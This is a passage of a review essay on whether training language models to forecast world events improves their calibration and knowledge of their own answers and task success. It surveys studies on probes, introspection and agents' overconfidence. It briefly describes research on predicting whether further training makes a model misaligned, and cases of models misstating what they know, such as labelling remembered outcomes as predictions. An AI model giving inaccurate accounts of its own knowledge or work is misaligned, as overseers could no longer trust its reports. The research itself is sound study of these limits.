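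It also wouldn't support the use Chandak and colleagues have in mind, because their rule only helps if the model is less confident on the questions it gets wrong. A model that states 9% on every question would always answer "I do not know", losing its few right answers along with the wrong ones, while a model that states 10% on every question would never trigger the rule.

A low ECE on one benchmark may just mean that the model's usual confidence happens to match its accuracy there. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes results for a model trained with DCPO, a method that trains reasoning and stated confidence separately. On DROP, a benchmark that the model mostly gets right, its ECE was only 0.023. But its AUROC was about 0.59, not far above chance, because its confidence stayed close to its average accuracy whatever the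 question. Models trained with calibration rewards had an ECE above 0.25 on six harder benchmarks, three of which consist of factual questions.

OpenForecaster's calibration improved on three benchmarks of differing difficulty, which is only slightly harder to explain as a general drop in confidence. A model might get 10% right on one benchmark and 60% on another, and always state 60% confidence on the first and 90% on the second. If training simply lowers every stated confidence by 25 points, its ECE falls from 0.50 to 0.25 on the harder benchmark and from 0.30 to 0.05 on the easier one, although the model has learned only to state lower confidence. An ECE near zero on both would be stronger evidence of better judgement, because the model would at least have to recognize which benchmark was harder.

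AUROC would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Chandak and colleagues report calibration on the benchmarks instead. Higher accuracy could also explain some of the improvement, as it did for the people who learned to tell European from American handwriting. That seems unlikely to be the main cause on GPQA-Diamond, because a model would learn little graduate-level science from news questions about people and places.

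Their results on forecasting questions give a rough measure of how much the model's judgement improved on those questions. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and its shifted Brier score (higher is better) rose from −0.009 to 0.086.

A model that is right 19.3% of the time and always states 19.3% would get a shifted score of 0.193², or 0.037. So the untrained model could have made nearly half of the total gain of 0.095 just by stating its average accuracy every time. Doing the same at the higher accuracy of 22.4% would have added another 0.013. No constant confidence could have produced the remaining 0.036, so the trained model's confidence must have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. But this may also have been true of the untrained model, with its overconfidence cancelling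 out the benefit.

The examples that the researchers print are consistent with a general move towards caution. In eight forecasts from the validation set, stated confidence ranged from 10% to 95% before training and from 20% to 60% after it. Average confidence was about 16 points higher in right answers than in wrong ones before training, and 15 points higher after. These eight examples were chosen because something had changed, so they can't establish a pattern. In another example, which the researchers label as a model that "learns to hedge", the model had to name a country that would face a new 25% American tariff. It first named South Korea with 85% confidence. Partway through training it was still wrong (the answer was India), but its confidence had fallen to 60%.

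### Did the events matter, or only the reward?

Even if OpenForecaster did become a better judge of its own answers, forecasting may not be the reason, because its training added both practice on world events and a reward for stating confidence honestly. Ordinary training for reasoning usually rewards only right answers, so it penalizes a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one.

Comparing the model before and after training cannot separate the effect of forecasting events from the effect of the reward. A suitable control would be a second copy of Qwen3-8B trained equally long with the same reward, but on ordinary questions such as trivia or school science. If the copy did just as well on SimpleQA, training on events would have had no advantage over training on ordinary questions.

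There is reason to suspect that the improvement came mostly from rewarding well-calibrated confidence, rather than from training on events. When Chandak and colleagues trained on the same events but rewarded accuracy alone, the model's confidence became worse than useless, so training on events without that reward doesn't teach calibration even about events. Xu and colleagues note that adding a Brier score to a reward for correctness has improved calibration in work outside forecasting. They also describe a small separate model that reads the text and corrects a forecaster's probabilities afterwards. It outperformed fine-tuning for forecasting, which suggests that some of the benefit of forecasting training is a correction that a separate model could apply equally well.

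Events could still be better training material than trivia. News provides a constant supply of new, hard questions. Qwen3-8B got only about a fifth of the open-ended questions right before training, so it had plenty of wrong answers to learn from. On questions that a model nearly always gets right, a reward for honest confidence teaches it little except to say 100%. These advantages seem plausible to me, but only a control like the one described above could show whether they matter.

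### Transfer between kinds of forecasting question

Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over, even to other forecasting questions. Chandak and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on the same number of questions but in different formats. The yes/no questions came from Manifold, a prediction market, and the open-ended ones from *Forbes* articles. They tested each copy on open-ended questions from *The Guardian* and yes/no questions from Metaculus.

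| Training questions | Open-ended forecasts: shifted Brier score (higher is better) | Yes/no forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | Starting point |
| 20,000 yes/no | 0.004 | Improved |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Improved |
| 20,000 open-ended | 0.086 | Did not improve |

Training on yes/no questions barely helped the model with open-ended ones, and training on open-ended questions did not help it with yes/no ones. This suggests that judging an event and judging one's own answer are partly separate skills, since only open-ended questions require the model to judge its own answer. If the model were learning a general sense of how uncertain it should be, training on one type of question would probably have helped more with the other.

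The format of the questions may explain only part of the difference. The Manifold questions covered five years, because many of them took a long time to resolve. Qwen3-8B had probably already been trained on text about some of the outcomes, so it may have been recalling answers rather than forecasting. The open-ended training questions were also more similar to the *Guardian* test, because the same automated method generated both from news articles.

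Still, the result affects how far we can generalize from OpenForecaster's success on the benchmarks to other forecasters. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on yes/no questions, and Ye and colleagues used questions with a fixed list of outcomes. If yes/no training hardly improves a model's confidence in its own answers about the news, it is unlikely to improve the model's confidence in answers about chemistry much. Training on open-ended questions is probably a better way to improve answer confidence through forecasting.

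The improvement in accuracy was also uneven across subjects. On the *Guardian* questions, OpenForecaster's accuracy rose from 22% to 33% on world news, but did not improve on sport and fell slightly on football. Only 20 questions were about world news, so the exact figures mean little. The model did well, however, on FutureX, a forecasting benchmark built by other researchers. On 86 yes/no and multiple-choice questions, it was more accurate than all the larger models in the comparison and had close to the best Brier score. It had trained on both formats by then, which fits the results in the table.

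### What is inside a trained forecaster?

A model's stated confidence may not reflect everything it has learned. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for a better estimate inside Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The company Eternis trained this model from Qwen3-8B on OpenForecaster's training questions. The two forecasters therefore have the same base model and similar training, but come from separate training runs.

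Eternis-Forecaster remained overconfident even about events, so there is little reason to expect its confidence to be well calibrated on other subjects. It got about 37% of its forecasts right but stated an average confidence of about 50%. When it stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. Below 50%, its confidence was nearly accurate.

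Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers passing through a model's layers, to estimate the chance that a new forecast was right. They trained it on many forecasts labelled right or wrong and left the forecaster itself unchanged. They did the same with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without training either to forecast.

| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
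|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probe was better calibrated than the stated confidence in all three models. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecaster's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". On this view, the model contains a good estimate of its chance of being right but outputs a different number.

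The figures for Eternis-Forecaster don't really establish that. Its stated confidence and the probe were equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the probe gave no extra information about which forecasts would fail. But the probe had thousands of examples of the model being right or wrong, from which it could learn the correct scale for confidence. Someone with the same examples could write a conversion table, in which 93% becomes 70% and 75% becomes 44%, and remove much of the error without looking inside the model.

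In the GLM models, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did, which suggests that the models contained some information about their answers that their stated confidence didn't reflect. After the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer or its probability, the difference remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but could have been due to chance for GLM-4.7-Flash. The trained forecaster showed no such difference. Perhaps forecasting training teaches a model to use more of this information when it states its confidence. That would be a good reason to expect transfer, because the same skill could help on any subject. But the forecaster and the GLM models come from different developers, and the GLM models were given different articles. The natural next step would be to train probes on Qwen3-8B before and after forecasting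 training.

Other results from the same study suggest that the skill depends heavily on the articles. Eternis-Forecaster answered correctly 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the right answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. The researchers also had another model write one misleading article for each of 489 questions. In 81% of cases, the forecaster followed the false article and cited it. A model like this could learn to be confident when an article offers an obvious candidate and doubtful when none does. That rule would be useful for forecasting but not for SimpleQA, which provides no articles.

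The forecaster's stated confidence also became less informative on later questions from Al Jazeera, where its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The probe remained better calibrated than the stated confidence, but its ECE rose to 0.140. These questions were still about the news, and much closer to the training material than questions from a chemistry exam would be.

The model seems to settle on its confidence very early. The researchers had a larger version, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer without writing out any reasoning. On 67% of questions, it gave the same answer as it usually gave after reasoning. Its confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90), and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. So its stated confidence mostly reflects a quick impression of the question and the articles, rather than a check of its own argument. Such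 impressions might carry over well to short factual questions, but they seem less suited to long tasks, where the model may go wrong at a step it hasn't yet considered.

The smaller forecaster also doesn't appear to base its confidence on how often it would give the same answer. When Sarfati and colleagues increased the randomness of its output, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but its average confidence stayed near 50%.

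The study also includes an experiment on mathematics, but it doesn't test whether forecasting skill transfers, because neither model had trained on forecasting. One was the original Qwen3-8B, and the other was a copy trained with DCPO. The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 maths problems and tested them on 580 attempts at problems from the AIME and AMC competitions.

In the original Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for the best alternative, which used the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. In the DCPO copy, the figures were 0.93 and 0.87. However, after the researchers corrected the scale of the DCPO copy's stated confidence, it had a slightly better ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143, where lower is better).

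This does show that Qwen3-8B, the starting point for both forecasters, already contains a good deal of information about whether its maths answers are right. Forecasting training would only need to teach the model to use that information when stating its confidence. Researchers could test whether it does by giving Eternis-Forecaster the same maths problems and comparing its stated confidence with the original model's.

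### Success at tasks and general ability

All of this evidence concerns confidence in answers. There appears to be no published study that trains a model to forecast world events and then tests whether it better predicts its own success at tasks or better estimates its general abilities. In their August 2026 survey of the field, Xu and colleagues mention OpenForecaster's calibration outside its training material. The gaps they identify in its testing, betting with real money and tournaments against experts, are also forms of forecasting.

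*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes close to testing this in some respects, because it includes both forecasting training and self-prediction. The task is to predict whether further training on a particular dataset will make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers don't want. The researchers trained one model, Inkling, to make these forecasts. Separately, they asked models to forecast how such further training would affect themselves, in case a model has private knowledge of how it would change. However, Inkling learned to forecast from outcomes for AI models rather than world events, and the self-prediction test did not depend on Inkling's forecasting training.

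One finding gives some hope for transfer to these broader self-assessments, although it comes from models with no forecasting training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of how often they would behave in particular ways with what they actually did. When the models had only a general description of the test, their predictions were almost uncorrelated with their behaviour (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.19 when they could see their own past results, and was 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions. But Claude Sonnet 4, given the same past results, predicted the models' behaviour better than they did, with a correlation of 0.28. Models were also no better at using their own history than at using another model's.

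If models have so little private insight into their behaviour, then predicting themselves mostly means reading a record of their past successes and failures and working out what is likely to happen next. That is much closer to event forecasting than introspection would be. A model trained to forecast might therefore make better use of such a record, even if it had learned nothing new about itself. But someone would still have to provide the record, and none exists for a task that no model has attempted.

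## How well do models know what they know when they answer questions?

Language models have some ability to judge their own answers before any forecasting training. How much that training could add depends on how good this ability is and where it comes from.

Much of the research on this question builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The study examined models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters that had been trained only to continue text, without the later training that turns such a model into a chat assistant.

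### Two measures of self-knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues used two measures. P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is right. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. To measure it, researchers let the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer with two options, (A) true and (B) false. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so they could read P(True) from the probability of "(A)" without asking the model for a number. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 50%. Adding twenty worked examples made it well calibrated but improved discrimination between correct and incorrect answers less.

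The model also did better when it saw five of its attempts at a question before judging one of them. If four attempts agree, their answer is more likely to be right. This agreement, called output consistency, is only a clue, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Seeing the attempts helped less with long answers such as computer code.

Larger models judged their own answers better in almost every test, and not just because their answers were better. Answers to which a model gave a P(True) above 50% were right more often than its answers overall, and this gap was wider for larger models.

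For P(IK), the researchers collected 30 attempts at each of many trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were right, the model received 20 training examples labelled as knowing the answer and 10 labelled as not knowing it. They then tested the largest model on other kinds of question. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming together. Neither version trained on the school maths problems.

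| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four kinds | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Discrimination partly carried over to new kinds of question, but calibration often did not. After training on trivia alone, the model was very good at separating the arithmetic questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as when it was also trained on arithmetic. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%. A test of whether training on forecasting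 improves self-knowledge could therefore miss a real gain if it measured only calibration.

P(IK) also responded to evidence in the prompt, although the model had trained on questions alone. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. So a model that had learned to judge its memory could also take account of text in the prompt. OpenForecaster would mostly have to generalise in the opposite direction, from judging supplied text to judging its memory.

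### What chat training and rewards for right answers do

Developers usually turn a text-continuing model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but that raising the "temperature" of the models' probabilities to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Raising the temperature moves the probabilities closer together. On a question with two options, this change turns 97% into 80% and 90% into about 71%. The order of the probabilities stays the same, so RLHF had mainly damaged their scale. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that this adjustment can't repair.

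Rewarding only right answers can also make a model's internal probabilities too extreme. Suppose a model has evidence that one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. If it gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of giving the first answer towards 100%, and that probability no longer reflects the 40% chance that the answer is wrong.

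Rewarding a model only for accuracy does not make the confidence it states in words match how often it is right, as Chandak and colleagues' training showed.

Training for reasoning may also make models less willing to admit ignorance. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which such training could make models worse at declining unanswerable questions. In the paper's own tests, however, GPT-5 had a better (lower) Brier score at its standard reasoning setting (0.117) than at its low one (0.141). These results are compatible because letting a trained model think longer about a question is different from training it further.

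Many chat models state about the same confidence regardless of the question. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on scientific questions and found that they mostly gave one of a few high confidence scores. Among models trained to follow instructions, these scores did not correlate with accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss models on hard questions.

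### Leading models in 2026

The best models do considerably better than this. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered physical situations, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could only guess, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model chose one of four answers and gave the probability that its answer was right.

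Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, mostly because it was severely overconfident about physical situations and words in books.

Overconfidence is still common, as it was in the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested, but it is no longer universal. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unguessable facts, the stronger models usually gave their confidence as 25% but were right far more often than that.

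The Brier scores also reflect discrimination. Always stating one's average accuracy *a* would give a score of *a*(1 − *a*), and only better discrimination can improve on that. One person also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |

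The two had almost the same Brier score. The volunteer answered fewer questions correctly, but their confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. This was partly because some kinds of question are obviously harder than others, as a question about a kiosk is harder than a sum. But if the volunteer had simply given their average accuracy on each of the four kinds of question as their confidence, they would have scored about 0.157, which is worse than their actual score. So they must also have distinguished right from wrong answers within each kind. Searching the internet probably helps with that, since a person knows whether they found the answer.

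There are fewer figures for models from late 2026. Anthropic reports in a system card, its published safety assessment of a model, that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, so it was no better at choosing when to decline.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could predict which of 87 open mathematical conjectures it could settle, and reports an AUROC of 0.714. This score does not measure the model's confidence in finished answers.

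Errors in the answer key can also distort measured calibration on expert questions. If 10% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer with full confidence will seem overconfident by 10 percentage points. *HLE-Verified* (2026) therefore compares models' accuracy and calibration error on the original and corrected versions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

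### Do models know which events they remember?

When researchers test a model's forecasting on past events, they need to know whether it has already read about the outcomes, and they can ask the model itself. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works, using 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts were monthly statistics, share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions.

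The researchers first asked each model to pick the right value from a short list. They then asked again, offering each value twice, once with the claim "I know this value" and once as a best guess, with the claim "I do not know this value". They measured accuracy only on the 1,340 facts that passed their controls. They left out numbers a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and gave equal weight to interest-rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates. Random guessing would then be right about 27% of the time.

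| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 was right much more often when it said it knew the answer. But when it said it didn't know something, that was not reliable evidence that it had never seen it. The gap was largest for share prices, where it got 59% right but said it knew only 5%.

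Part of this may come from what "know" means. A model that is 75% sure of a number could reasonably say it doesn't know the number and then guess correctly. GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021 but picked the right one, $55.51, from four options, which is easier than recalling it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that stated probabilities may behave differently from these multiple-choice claims.

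GPT-5 was much better than Llama 3.3 70B at judging when its knowledge ended. GPT-5's accuracy and its claims of knowledge both fell after the third quarter of 2024, which matches the cutoff date OpenAI gives, and it denied knowing any of the later facts. Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

Telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date doesn't solve the problem. With this instruction, GPT-5 said it already knew 1% of outcomes, down from 39%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. For the period its knowledge covered, it labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were right. For later periods, it got 39% right. Anyone who trusted the labels would therefore overestimate its forecasting skill, because many of the answers labelled as predictions came from memory.

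Qwen3-8B, the model from which OpenForecaster was trained, had the opposite fault. It claimed to know 71% of the facts but scored only slightly better than chance, and it was barely more accurate on the facts it claimed to know than on the rest. Forecasting training therefore had plenty of room to improve its judgement of what it knew. Giving OpenForecaster the same questions would be an easy way to test whether it had become more selective about which facts it claims to know.

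### Does a model know anything about itself that an observer does not?

People seem to have privileged access to their own minds. Someone with a headache, for example, knows about it in a way that an observer can't. Researchers disagree about whether language models have anything similar. If a model can detect signs of a wrong answer that outsiders can't, training could teach it to report them. Otherwise, it has to judge its own answers much as it would judge another model's.

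Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without writing the reply first. They also trained GPT-4o on the same kind of record of Llama's behaviour. Both models then predicted how Llama would behave on new sets of prompts. If the record contained everything useful for predicting Llama's behaviour, Llama should have had no advantage over GPT-4o.

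Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama. GPT-4o was also better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o's behaviour (49.4% against 36.6%), so the advantage wasn't simply due to one model being stronger. More training data didn't close the gap.

Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to imitate another model's replies, which changed its behaviour, and then asked it to predict its own behaviour again. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had never been trained to predict the new behaviour. The researchers concluded that models can introspect, perhaps by working out internally what they would say.

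This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they had yet to write. The advantage also disappeared on a task more closely related to confidence in answers, which was to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that GPT-4o might predict Llama badly because the two models differ in many ways, not because GPT-4o lacks an inside view of Llama. They asked 21 models questions such as which of two sentences was better English, then compared the answers with the probabilities each model gave to the sentences. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's answers matched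 its own probabilities no better than expected from the similarity between models.

Evidence on the other side has the same problem. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own internal workings did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. But explanations also improved when the explaining model was more similar to the model it explained. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model does have an advantage in predicting itself because it can use its own learned concepts, but that this advantage doesn't show it is aware of its own processing.

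*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a correct self-report is introspection only if another model with the same information couldn't do as well. In its test, models judge the temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) at which they wrote a sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' internal workings, models judged their own temperature no better than other models' temperatures.

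Newer experiments have mostly failed to find that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for small prompt changes that alter a model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of such changes on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the effects on the other as well as the other did.

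*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used a wider range of questions, including how likely a model was to answer correctly. Training improved the models' predictions about themselves, but the paper found no consistent sign that this came from privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that outside observers lack. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence on privileged access "mixed", which seems fair for predictions of behaviour.

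### Private knowledge of being right

A model might be able to predict its own answer by simulating it and still not know whether the answer is true, because that depends on the world. So even if Binder's result is correct, we may learn little from it about models' confidence in their answers.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see Llama's answer, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether that answer was correct, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

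Showing a model a record of past results improved its confidence estimates even without training. Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B state its confidence in answers written by Gemma 3 27B. When they also showed it five similar questions and whether the answers had been right, its AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.119. This fits the finding in *Strangers to Themselves* that an outside model can make better use of a model's record than the model itself can.

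However, comparisons on ordinary sets of questions could hide some private knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so an observer can predict most of a model's mistakes from which questions are hard for models in general. To remove this advantage, the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They trained probes to predict a model's correctness from either its own internal state or another model's as it read the same question.

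On these questions, a model's own state was slightly more informative about factual answers than the best alternative. On the trivia set, it raised the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034, depending on the model. It gave no consistent advantage on maths problems. The factual advantage grew in the model's deeper layers, which Ashuach and colleagues think reflects whether the model has retrieved something from memory.

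Kadavath and colleagues found a similar effect in 2022. They trained two models of equal size on different text and compared their P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's P(IK) averaged 46% on questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on those that only the other model did. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%.

These results don't show that models report this private knowledge, because a probe can find information that a model never uses when it states its confidence. They do suggest that forecasting training could help models judge from a question how hard it is for models like them, since this resembles judging how uncertain an event is. That judgement seems to account for most of a model's ability to predict whether it will be right. The smaller, private part is judging whether it has retrieved a fact, and forecasting gives little practice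 at this because the model usually reads its evidence in news articles.

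## How well do models predict whether they will succeed at a task?

Language models usually overestimate their chance of completing a task. Researchers have found this in models released between 2024 and autumn 2026, on tasks ranging from writing short Python functions to doing household chores in a simulator. Most models still do better than chance at telling the tasks they will complete from those they won't. Recent models may underestimate their general ability, however, according to a quick experiment from December 2026.

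### Before the work begins

In their first and simplest test, Barkan and colleagues showed each model 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. Separately, they had it write the code and tested the result. All the models were overconfident, although the prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would have serious consequences. Most did better than chance at telling which problems they would solve (an AUROC above 0.5).

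More capable models weren't generally better at predicting whether they would succeed. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC showed a trend. Claude models improved on both as their general ability rose, but most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. All of these models are now old, with release dates from spring 2024 to late 2025. The experiment measured something like a first impression, because the researchers switched off reasoning to prevent models from solving the problem before making their prediction.

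Three models overestimated how often they would succeed at repairing real software, which takes many steps. Kaddour and colleagues tested them on 100 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines across four files. Before each attempt, a second copy of the model read the code, without being able to run or edit it, and estimated the chance that the first copy would succeed. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 70% and succeeded on 35% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 64% and succeeded on 27%. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22%, but its average estimate was 99%, so its estimates could hardly vary from task to task.

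Predicting each model's overall success rate every time would have given a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' own estimates were worse, at 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34. Kaddour and colleagues also tried other prompts and combinations of estimates, but none beat the constant forecast. Good event forecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened, so forecasting training might help with this error. But the model would need to know how often it succeeds at such tasks, and questions about elections and prime ministers don't contain that information.

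These three models are about a year old. Anthropic has since announced Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and, in September 2026, Opus 5.5, according to the dates in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a paper on coding agents.

*Blind Spots* covers three newer models: GLM-5.2, which is a leading model with downloadable weights, and the small models Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder of its two sets of command-line tasks, every model lowered its estimates of success, but by less than its actual success rate fell. Overconfidence therefore grew by two or three percentage points, reaching 15 points for GLM-5.2 and 41 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

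On one of these tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both put their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 completed it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both estimates seem to reflect how hard the task looked, without accounting for the model's own ability. On another task, the estimates were roughly right. Qwen3.5-9B gave 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 gave 96% and succeeded 29 times. So the small model sometimes gives a low estimate for a task beyond its ability, but not reliably.

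### While the work is under way

Barkan and colleagues expected models that start out too optimistic to correct themselves as they run into problems. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one. The researchers told each model that it was being evaluated on the accuracy of its estimates rather than on its success at the repairs.

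Most of the models did not get better at predicting their success as they worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after the work than at the first step for four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. In the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which helped, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

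Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend as the work progressed. They showed additional copies of each model the record of an attempt at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and then the finished software fix.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
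| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC three-quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Confidence fell so far that Claude was underconfident by the three-quarter mark. The drop brought the average estimates closer to the truth, but the models lost confidence about equally in attempts that would succeed and attempts that would fail. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points).

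The two studies probably disagree because they asked for estimates in different ways. Barkan and colleagues had the model doing the task rate its own progress, and it could see all its earlier estimates and remarks. Kaddour and colleagues gave a new copy of the model a record of the unfinished work and suggested that it look for signs of confusion. A half-finished repair also looks less likely to work than a finished one, whatever its quality. In both studies, seeing the work in progress did little to help most models predict whether it would succeed.

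Discrimination during a task is also easy to mismeasure. Suppose successful attempts take 5 steps, failed ones take 30, and an agent with no idea how it is doing lowers its confidence a little at every step. Most estimates from failed attempts then come late and are low. Pooling the estimates from all steps gives an AUROC of about 0.92, even though at any given step the agent states the same confidence whether the attempt will succeed or fail.

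*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) shows that pooling predictions from different steps can hide a model's failure to distinguish between tasks. On 64 household tasks in a text-based simulator, a small untrained model had a pooled AUROC of 0.78, but before its first step it gave its chance of success as exactly 50% on every task. Barkan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing different tasks at the same step.

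### After the work

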